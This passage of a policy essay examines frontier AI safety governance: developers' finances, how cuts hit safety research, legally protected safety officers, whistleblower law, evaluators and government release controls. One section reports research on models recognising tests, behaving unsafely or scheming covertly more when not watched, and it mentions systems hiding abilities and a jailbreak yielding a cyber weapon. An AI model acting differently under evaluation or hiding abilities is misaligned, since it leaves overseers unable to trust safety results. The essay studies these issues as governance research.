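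Anthropic has more money and larger spending commitments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's pre-listing filing, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Its November listing raised another $81 billion. Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in commitments, mostly for computing, and an amended filing raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

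Most of that is far off. About $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 30, 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion works out to $67 billion a year, so that year's obligations slightly exceed its revenue without further growth. The company can easily cover the difference for now. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the bottom tenth of its forecasts, since ordering too little computing would send customers to competitors and ordering too much could leave it unable to pay.

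These commitments work somewhat like the debt in Cohn and Wardlaw's study, because Anthropic must pay for some of the capacity even if it does not use it. If revenue fell, the company could not save much by cutting computing capacity, so it would have to look for savings elsewhere, chiefly in new projects and staff, including safety researchers.

The leading developers publish little about how many people work on safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in March that their safety staff might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. The estimate is probably out of date, because Anthropic has since been moving staff into safety work.

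Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development between July 13 and 20 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). A single week may not be typical. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers track such figures. Repeated measurements would make an unannounced cut to safety work much easier to see.

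The 6% also gives a rough upper limit on what a cut could save. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Even if all of that had gone to research, the safety share would cost about $2.4 billion a year at that rate, or 3% of the obligations due over the next 12 months. Cutting safety research would save too little to rescue a company in trouble. Unfortunately, this protects it less than it should, since Microsoft eliminated a team of seven even though doing so saved almost nothing.

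### How a 40% cut would fall

The earlier cuts suggest that managers protect work that the law requires or customers want, and cut other work instead. A simple example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be.

Suppose a developer has a safety budget of 100 units and spends it on three kinds of work:

- Legally required work costs 20 units. It includes the tests and reports that California's law demands.
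- Work that sells costs 45 units, for example training agents not to cheat.
- Discretionary research costs 35 units. It covers problems that no law mentions and few customers notice, such as how a model might come to hide its goals.

The company then cuts every department's budget by 40%, so the safety budget has to fall by 40 units. The loss to discretionary research depends on how well managers protect everything else:

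Cut to discretionary research = 40 − cut to required work − cut to work that sells

| Type of work | Before | Every type loses 40% | Required work protected | Required work protected, work that sells loses only 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legally required | 20 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Work that sells | 45 | 27 | 27 | 36 |
| Discretionary research | 35 | 21 | 13 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The total is the same in each case, but discretionary research loses 40%, 63% or 89% of its budget. In the last case the company would have almost stopped studying the dangers it understands least, yet it could truthfully say that it had treated safety like every other department and met all its legal duties.

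The split between the types affects what gets cut, and a company can change it. Under California's law, any test that a developer promises in its framework counts as legally required until the developer rewrites the framework, so a company looking for savings would have a reason to shorten its framework first. If the law instead required 15 of the 35 units of discretionary research, those 15 would survive, but the company would have to cut more from the other 20 and from the work that sells, because the legal duty would not add any money.

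The assumption that safety loses the same share as everything else could be wrong in either direction. Microsoft's ethics team lost a far larger share than the company as a whole. Safety might lose a smaller share at Anthropic, where the founders care a good deal about catastrophic risk and keep substantial voting power.

### Whether a downturn would slow the race

A downturn could also make AI safer. Companies with less money would train fewer large models, which would give safety research more time to catch up. They might also hurry less, since a developer loses less by waiting when its competitors are struggling.

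The pressure to launch early depends on whether the whole industry is in trouble or only one company. A company that falls behind while its rivals prosper has more reason to rush, as Google did with Bard. At the end of 2026, OpenAI looks more like a company in that position. Google's latest model is taking market share, Amazon has released a well-received open model, and Anthropic's shares are trading 45% above their offer price.

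Trouble at one large company can spread to others, however. On December 4, the day after the head of Nvidia faced hostile questions in the Senate, the report on OpenAI's revenue helped push Nvidia's shares down 8%. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%. If investors stopped paying for new data centers, every developer that relies on them would have to slow down. Google and Meta could keep going longer because advertising pays for their AI work.

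The layoffs of 2022 and 2023 are some evidence against expecting a downturn to ease the pressure to launch AI quickly. While technology companies were cutting staff in large numbers, Microsoft and Google sped up their AI launches. But that downturn hit almost everything except AI, and money moved toward AI. A collapse in AI spending would be different, and nothing comparable has happened since these companies became large.

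Fixed computing contracts would also weaken the braking effect. A developer that had to pay for its computers regardless could run safety experiments on the idle ones at almost no extra cost, so safety researchers might have more computing power than before. The developer could also use the idle computers to train its next model. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its filing that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over improving AI. With shareholders worried about falling revenue, most of the idle capacity would probably go to developing better models.

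## Officers whose independence is protected by law

Microsoft could close its ethics team because no law required the company to have one. In a few other fields, the law requires an organization to appoint someone to check its conduct and limits its power to dismiss that person. The best-known example is the EU's data protection officer, and large online platforms and banks have similar posts. A law could require frontier developers to have such an officer too.

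### What protection consists of

An officer's independence depends on six things:

- Security from dismissal: the company cannot fire or punish the officer for doing the job.
- Resources: the company must provide enough time, staff and money.
- Access to information: the officer can see what the company is doing.
- A direct line to the board: managers cannot edit or hold back the officer's conclusions.
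- A duty to report outside: the officer must tell a regulator about certain problems.
- Stop authority: the officer can block or delay a decision.

No existing post has all six. The last row describes a proposal in Congress, and the Boeing row covers the years before a reform in 2020.

| Post | Dismissal | Resources | Information | Line to the board | Reporting outside | Stop authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
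| EU data protection officer | Banned as a response to doing the job | Required | Required | Yes | Must cooperate with the regulator, but need not volunteer violations | No |
| EU platform compliance officer | Head removable only with the board's approval | Required | Not spelled out | Yes | Must cooperate with regulators | No |
| EU bank chief risk officer | Only with the board's approval | Required | Required | Yes | Usually through the bank | Only if the bank grants a veto |
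| Boeing employees who certified aircraft | Little protection in practice | Boeing decided | Yes | No | Worked for the regulator, but through a Boeing office | Yes, by refusing approval |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | No legal protection | Anthropic decides | Yes | Yes | No | Shared with the chief executive |
| Government evaluators in the draft SAFE AI Act | Outside the company's control | Presumably public money | They would work inside the company | Not needed | They would work for the government | Held by the Commerce Secretary |

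### The data protection officer

Article 37 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires a data protection officer at every public authority except courts acting in their judicial role. It also requires one at organizations whose main activities involve large-scale, systematic monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data such as health or criminal records.

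Article 38 contains most of the protections. The organization must involve the officer in good time in every data protection issue, may not tell the officer how to do the job, and may not dismiss or penalize the officer for doing it. Under Article 39, the officer advises staff, monitors compliance, comments on impact assessments and deals with the regulator. The organization still makes the decisions and is responsible for them, so it can lawfully reject the officer's advice.

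The ban on dismissal is narrower than it sounds. In *Case C‑534/20* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a dispute involving Leistritz, a German company that had made its head of legal affairs its data protection officer. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, *Court of Justice of European Union rules on national laws*, Leistritz dismissed her in July 2018 because it was restructuring and planned to outsource both roles. German courts found this unlawful because German law allows the dismissal of a data protection officer only for a serious reason, and a restructuring is not one.

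The EU court let the German rule stand. The GDPR forbids dismissing an officer for performing their tasks, and a country may add stronger protection as long as it does not undermine the law's aims, as protecting an officer who is no longer competent would. In a country without a stricter rule, a company could apparently remove its officer in a genuine restructuring. Technology companies broke up several of their ethics and safety teams through restructurings, so a copy of the GDPR's ban would not have protected those teams.

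The second limit concerns conflicts of interest. X-FAB Dresden dismissed a data protection officer who also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees in German companies. The employer considered the two positions incompatible, as the employment law alliance L&E Global (2023) explains. The CJEU held in *Case C‑453/21* (2023) that a conflict exists if the officer's other job involves deciding why and how the organization processes personal data. National courts must check this case by case, and Germany's Federal Labour Court later sided with X-FAB. The principle is useful for AI because it would keep the person who decides what to train from also judging whether the training is safe.

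### What regulators found when they asked

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities investigated whether these protections work. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates them, published the results in *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The authorities contacted 61,962 organizations and officers, and 17,490 completed the questionnaire. One authority supplied 10,257 of those responses, so the board mostly averaged the national results instead of pooling all the responses.

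Some authorities questioned organizations and others questioned the officers themselves. The officers were less positive:

| Answer | Organizations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| The organization always consults the officer on data protection issues | 27.9% | 20.8% |
| The officer always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organization follows the officer's opinions "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |

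These groups mostly come from different countries, so national differences may explain part of the gap. But organizations also had a reason to look good. The consultant Phil Lee, quoted in *EDPB coordinated enforcement sheds light on DPO compliance* from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, pointed out that regulators could open investigations based on the answers.

The regulators found several other problems. In the median country, about 14% of respondents said the officer received instructions on how to do the job, which the GDPR forbids. About a third had the officer draft or carry out impact assessments, although the officer is supposed to check them. In seven countries, more than a fifth said their officer belonged to top management, which makes a conflict of interest more likely. Fewer than half of the officers worked full time in the role.

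Lack of money was mainly a problem in the public sector. Resources were sufficient in 91% of cases where authorities questioned private organizations, and in 66% where they questioned public ones. A frontier developer could easily afford an officer, so the answers about consultation are more relevant to AI. The law got nearly every organization surveyed to appoint an officer if it needed one (only 12 admitted they hadn't), but it was much less successful at getting managers to ask the officer's opinion. The survey didn't measure whether the officers reduced harm.

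### Officers at platforms and banks

Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have a compliance function separate from their operations. The head of that function must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the board, and the company can remove that person only with the board's approval. The compliance officers organize the yearly outside audit and check that the company has identified the risks its service creates.

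This protects the head of compliance better than the GDPR would against an executive who reorganizes the company, because the board has to agree to the removal. It doesn't help if the board itself wants the officer gone. The earlier signs that trust and safety work is narrowing toward compliance also suggest that protecting the officer would protect only the work the law describes.

EU banking law has much the same rule for the head of risk management, usually called the chief risk officer. In a 2012 study of American banks, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that those whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better stock returns during the 2007–2008 crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Well-run banks may be more likely to choose that arrangement, so the study can't show that the reporting line caused the difference.

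The post also has to be filled. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, while rising interest rates were reducing the value of its bonds. It failed in March 2023.

### Boeing's certifying employees

Boeing is a warning because the employees who checked its aircraft had stop authority but little independence. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. These employees once dealt directly with FAA engineers, but from 2009 Boeing chose them, and they worked through a Boeing office that dealt with the agency.

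Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The House transportation committee found that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of this software and judged the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees who certified work on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency.

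A 2016 Boeing survey helps explain the silence. In it, 39% of the certifying employees who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. They could have refused approval, but their managers, salaries and career prospects were all at Boeing, which was competing hard with Airbus and wanted the aircraft finished.

Congress reformed the system in 2020, so the FAA now approves the people Boeing selects, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. But an expert panel concluded in 2024 that Boeing could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. A ban on dismissal is therefore not enough if the company still controls promotions and bonuses. This matters a great deal at frontier developers, where much of an employee's pay may be in shares.

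### Risk officers and auditors at AI companies

Anthropic comes closest among frontier developers to having a chief risk officer. Stelling and colleagues found that it was the only one of twelve companies whose framework described such a post in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role, and the study gave the other eight no credit for one.

Under version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, training and release decisions needed approval from both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer also received reports of non-compliance and had to promptly tell the board about any that posed a material risk of catastrophic harm. But no law protects the post, and Anthropic can rewrite the policy that created it. Jared Kaplan was also the company's chief science officer when he took the post in 2024. By the standard in the X-FAB case, that would probably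 be a conflict of interest, since he would be reviewing research he helped direct.

No prominent proposal from 2025 or 2026 seems to call for a statutory AI safety officer with a data protection officer's security from dismissal. The EU's code of practice comes closest. Its signatories must make a senior manager, such as a chief risk officer, responsible for monitoring how the company handles catastrophic and other systemic risks, and that manager cannot also run research or product development. The code doesn't give the manager any special protection from removal.

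The code also requires signatories to make someone responsible for assurance, meaning evidence for the board that the company's risk controls work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose that internal auditors do this. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, as they already do at banks and listed companies. They could examine three things:

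- The model, for example whether its safety tests reflect how it really behaves.
- The systems around it, such as monitoring and protection of the weights.
- Governance, including who can override a safety decision.

Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive, slow down releases and soon go out of date. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid longer. An audit of the surrounding systems might have found sooner that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for its contractors, because such audits check whether safeguards work in real use.

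Major releases come roughly every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, so an auditor on a yearly cycle would miss about three between visits. Internal auditors also normally can't stop anything, and Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks no credit for involving them.

### Whistleblowers

Whistleblower protection covers employees who report a danger, whatever post they hold. Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 shows why they might need it. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave little help because they protect people who report violations of the law, and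 the dangers that worried him mostly didn't break any law.

California's SB 53 partly fixes this. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly pass the reports to their directors. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed the person anyway.

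Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to California's AI law narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. The law covers employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a danger may therefore have no protection under it.

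Two recent disputes at OpenAI would probably fall outside the law as well. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Her concerns were serious but did not meet the law's definition of catastrophic. The three researchers dismissed in October had been in contact with METR, an outside evaluator. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to outside evaluators, even those the company has hired.

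Adding evaluators to the list would be a simple improvement. Congress is also considering broader rules. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) reports that a federal draft from June 2026 includes whistleblower protections. But in September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits as a minimum, and mentioned whistleblower protection only among other measures that deserved attention.

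### Evaluators inside the company

The main American proposals rely more on outsiders. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026, and the draft text on December 2. Jacobs justified the act by saying, "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

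The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of three serious federal bills. The other two rely on independent verification organizations rather than government testing. Emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but most of the act would take 18 months to start, a very long time at the current pace of AI development.

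Anthropic's draft bill would give outsiders less power. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks to it within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the developer could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

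All of these plans need evaluators who know what to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's own blueprint for federal rules depend on methods that do not exist yet. Governments are pursuing outside audits anyway. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. California's proposed Assure Act would place third-party auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026).

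The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept its own resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and bank regulators station examiners at the largest American banks. Examiners at JPMorgan nevertheless failed to prevent the "London Whale" trading loss of about $6 billion in 2012, partly because the bank did not give them the information they needed. Even on site, an evaluator who depends on the developer's staff for data, computing power and explanations could have the same trouble.

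### Whether protection without stop authority would have helped

Legal protection would have made the least difference where the most senior people knew about the objection and went ahead anyway. Zuckerberg heard both sides before he weakened Sparing Sharing, Facebook's plan to limit the influence of hyperactive users, so an officer he could not fire would have changed little. The case of Bard is less clear. If the two reviewers had been able to report directly to the board, they could have sent it their recommendation to block the launch without Gennai editing it first. But Google's leaders already knew that staff were worried, and they were in a hurry to respond to ChatGPT, so they would probably still have launched Bard as an experiment.

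Protection would have mattered more when someone kept information from the people in charge. An officer with a duty to report to OpenAI's directors could have told them within weeks about the GPT-4 test in India and about what the joint safety board had really approved. If someone at OpenAI had been required to report serious incidents to the affected authorities, Australia might have learned about the Medicare breach in June instead of September.

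How much these laws limit dismissals depends heavily on their wording. Under a rule like the GDPR's, the three OpenAI researchers would have had to show that the company fired them for doing their job, and OpenAI could have cited its rules on sensitive information. Under the German rule, OpenAI would have needed a serious reason and had to defend it in court. It might have won, but outsiders would then know much more about what safety staff may say to an evaluator. Neither rule would have done much for Microsoft's ethics team, because these laws protect a single officer and not the colleagues who do most of the work.

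So protection without stop authority would probably have changed what boards and regulators knew in several cases, but it would have changed the final decision in only a few. This is a good argument for stop authority, but the Boeing case shows that a company's own employees may not use it when their careers depend on the product. It is safer to give that authority to someone outside the company, as the draft SAFE AI Act does, and to require a protected officer inside it to tell that person what the company knows. An outside decision-maker has weaknesses too. The Commerce Secretary is a political appointee who may be under pressure to favor American companies and would have to judge technical evidence quickly.

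A more modest rule would discourage developers from overriding the officer. A developer that released a model against its safety officer's written advice would have to record its reasons and send them to the regulator at once. The company would still make the decision, but the chief executive could no longer make it privately. The European survey suggests that such a rule would have to be explicit, since in the median country only about 35% of respondents said their organization always documented its reasons for rejecting the officer's advice.

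## Where the risks, the companies and the incentives differ

Data protection officers, bank examiners and aircraft inspectors can learn from long records of past breaches, losses and crashes. A safety officer at a frontier developer would have no such record for the worst risks. This is one of several differences between responsible-AI governance and frontier safety governance that affect all the causes of failure and survival. Some give safety teams more power than ethics teams had, and others give them less.

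### Learning from harm

Bias and privacy harms happen often, and to people who can complain and sue. In 2020 Detroit police arrested a man in front of his family because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a picture of a shoplifter. He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed that police would no longer make arrests based only on such a match. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over its use of face recognition on Illinois users' photos, and in late 2021 it shut the system down. Ethics staff still lost many arguments, but cases like these let them show managers actual victims and legal costs.

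Safety teams are in a weaker position than ethics teams were because staff who work on catastrophic risk mostly can't point to past harms. Stelling and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries improved their safety practices gradually, by learning from accidents, and that an irreversible or global harm would remove the chance to learn. Nobody can recall a released pathogen the way a regulator can ground an aircraft type after a crash. A skeptical manager can also cite each year without a disaster as evidence that the safety team worries too much.

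The disadvantage is smaller where minor failures resemble major ones. The break-in at Hugging Face did little damage compared with what a more capable model could do, yet it led OpenAI to pause some training and tighten its security. Misbehaving agents will probably keep producing such warnings. Failed attempts to make biological weapons with a model's help may not, because they may go unnoticed.

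### Tests that a model can recognize

Safety teams do have the advantage that they can test a model for a dangerous ability before it hurts anyone. Developers in the early studies of responsible AI sometimes discovered a bias by luck. A frontier developer can have a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in, and executives will find the result harder to dismiss than a prediction about how users might feel.

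Models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

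Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they behave better because of it. The evidence on behavior is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control robots, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% when it did not. But in one case the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct answer, then carried out the dangerous instruction anyway. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites stronger evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. When researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, it misbehaved covertly more often, and when they added such reasoning, less often.

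Vishwarupe and colleagues use invented numbers to show how this can reverse a safety conclusion:

Rate in real use = rate in tests + the amount by which tests suppress the behavior

Suppose a developer will accept a model that schemes against its users up to 10% of the time. The model schemes in 5% of tests, so it passes. If recognizing the tests lowers that rate by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%. Running more of the same tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would recognize those too.

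Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that detected an emissions test, but an AI model may learn to detect tests and behave differently during them without anyone intending it. Even an honest developer can therefore publish a misleading result. Ethics teams rarely had this problem, since a hiring tool doesn't detect when an auditor is checking it.

OpenAI researchers have found a partial solution. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. Models suspected they were being tested about as rarely as they did in real use. When a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the method had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, versus 54% for OpenAI's usual set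 of difficult prompts. The method can still be badly wrong, as when one form of cheating turned out to be 21 times more common than predicted.

The method works best on frequent problems, and most of the harms that ethics teams handled were frequent. Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new kind of misbehavior only if it occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 conversations. On a service with a billion conversations a week, misbehavior that occurred in one of every million would occur 1,000 times a week and could easily escape notice. For rare and severe dangers, developers still need specially designed tests, which models recognize as tests most easily.

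### A few companies and scarce researchers

Only a handful of companies can train frontier models, which makes some cooperation easier. Vykhrest recalls that social media platforms took years to set up a formal system for sharing information about terrorist content. In June 2026 Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common severity scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. But the collective action problem remains, because each company still fears that the others will carry on if it stops.

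The people who can build these models are scarce too. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Many safety researchers have similar technical skills, so they can find another job more easily than most of the social scientists and philosophers on ethics teams could. This gives companies a reason to keep these researchers happy. Stelling and colleagues cite research that found AI companies often respond to public criticism when their reputation affects hiring.

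But employees don't always use this power for safety. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors brought him back and resigned. Many of them held shares that would have lost much of their value if the company collapsed. Because researchers were hard to replace, the threat helped defeat the board, the only body at OpenAI that could remove its chief executive.

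Scarcity doesn't protect individual researchers very well either. OpenAI fired Korbak about three months after its study of simulated releases appeared, though he was one of the main researchers on it. Employees also had collective power in the earlier period, since Google decided in 2018 not to renew the Maven contract after thousands of them protested. Researchers' bargaining power looks like a modest advantage for frontier safety.

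### Government intervention in releases

Governments intervened in responsible AI mostly through fines and lawsuits after the fact. Italy was a partial exception. In March 2023 its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks, until it added privacy information and an age check. The American government now treats the most capable models as a security matter, and in 2026 it went considerably further.

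The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other selected partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to be covered. The order's section on the framework may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Trump had delayed an earlier version because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

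Within ten days the government had forced a company to withdraw two models:

- June 9: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group for defensive cybersecurity.
- June 12: The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.
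- June 26: The department let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos* reports. The same day, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.
- June 30: The government lifted the controls on Fable 5, and public access returned on July 1, 19 days after the order.

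Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He finds the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order gave no details and that the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws. Anthropic later said that the report came from Amazon researchers, and that every older or weaker model it tested could produce the same attack demonstration. If so, the order was out of proportion to the danger.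 But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its evidence.

The intervention did produce safety work quickly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and substantial computing power for testing. Responsible-AI staff found that citing a legal requirement could overcome almost any resistance. Safety staff can now make a similar argument, that a weak safeguard could get the company's best product pulled from the market overnight.

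That argument would be stronger if the government's requirements were public. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it was unclear even which models the framework covered. A company can't design safeguards to meet a secret standard, so it may put more effort into staying on good terms with officials. The center, a progressive think tank, also warns that a president could use approvals to reward friends and punish critics.

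Government pressure can also weaken a company's own limits. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that in February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Google dropped a similar restriction of its own in 2025. The government therefore strengthens safety work on the dangers it cares about, mainly cyberattacks, but weakens limits on what it wants to do itself.

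### The argument that little has changed

Some critics would say that these differences matter less than they seem. Google, Microsoft and Meta run both kinds of governance, with the same executives, shareholders and launch deadlines. Google dropped its weapons pledge and updated its frontier framework in the same post. On this view, companies prefer to discuss catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful and has no victims who can sue. Gebru, Mitchell and two coauthors argued similarly in March 2023 that the open letter asking for a six-month pause dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored harms that AI companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data.

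There are signs of such a shift in attention. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects in their 2025 report but left them out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on frontier risks and complement a United Nations panel with a wider remit. This division of labor is sensible if people read the work of both groups. California's whistleblower law protects some employees who warn of a catastrophe, but it would probably not have protected the OpenAI executive who raised concerns about children.

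Public concern about one AI risk doesn't seem to reduce concern about another, though. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed headlines about AI to about 10,800 people in a series of experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about present harms. The two kinds of risk may still compete for companies' budgets and legislators' time, which are much more limited.

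The critics are largely right about incentives, since deadlines, reorganizations and promises that companies can revise have weakened both kinds of governance. Their case for treating the two as rivals is weaker. Vykhrest argues that the split between "AI doomers" and "AI ethicists" leads each side to overlook lessons, and both would gain from independent audits and real stop authority. Lawsuits over present harms might also help with the feedback problem. Parents have sued over teenagers who died by suicide after talking to chatbots, and if those cases force a company to build better monitoring, it could use some of that monitoring to look for more dangerous behavior.

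### The argument that the earlier record is too mild

The opposite objection is that the history of ethics teams gives too optimistic a picture of the future. Vykhrest argues that the stakes are now higher and that there is less time to correct mistakes. Companies have also abandoned commitments sooner. Google's weapons pledge lasted more than six years, while Anthropic's general pause commitment lasted about two and a half, and OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after ten months. Stelling and colleagues add that an advanced system might hide its abilities or get around the restrictions on it, a problem no ethics team faced.

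The strongest part of this objection concerns how much failure is tolerable. A company whose reviews miss a serious bias once in a hundred releases is doing well, because it can repair most of the damage. The same record would be alarming if the missed fault were irreversible:

Chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − chance per release)^(number of releases)

Suppose three companies each make a major release every 110 days, or about 100 releases in ten years. If each release had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. At 0.1% per release, it would be about 10%. The per-release risks are invented, and the formula assumes they are independent. A near miss would probably make companies more careful for a while, and more capable models would probably be more dangerous. Still, the calculation shows why a practice that was good enough for an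 ethics team could be inadequate for frontier AI safety.

Acting early also has risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that move too soon may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. Vykhrest gives the example of Germany's 2017 law on illegal online speech, which lawmakers wrote in response to a crisis and which turned out to be imprecise.

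The objection also leaves out what has improved. Frontier safety now has leaders who say they fear a disaster, and some safety research pays for itself. Lawmakers turned safety frameworks into legal duties within about two years of the first one. These advantages might not offset the higher stakes, but they make the earlier record too pessimistic a guide in some respects, even though it is too mild in others.
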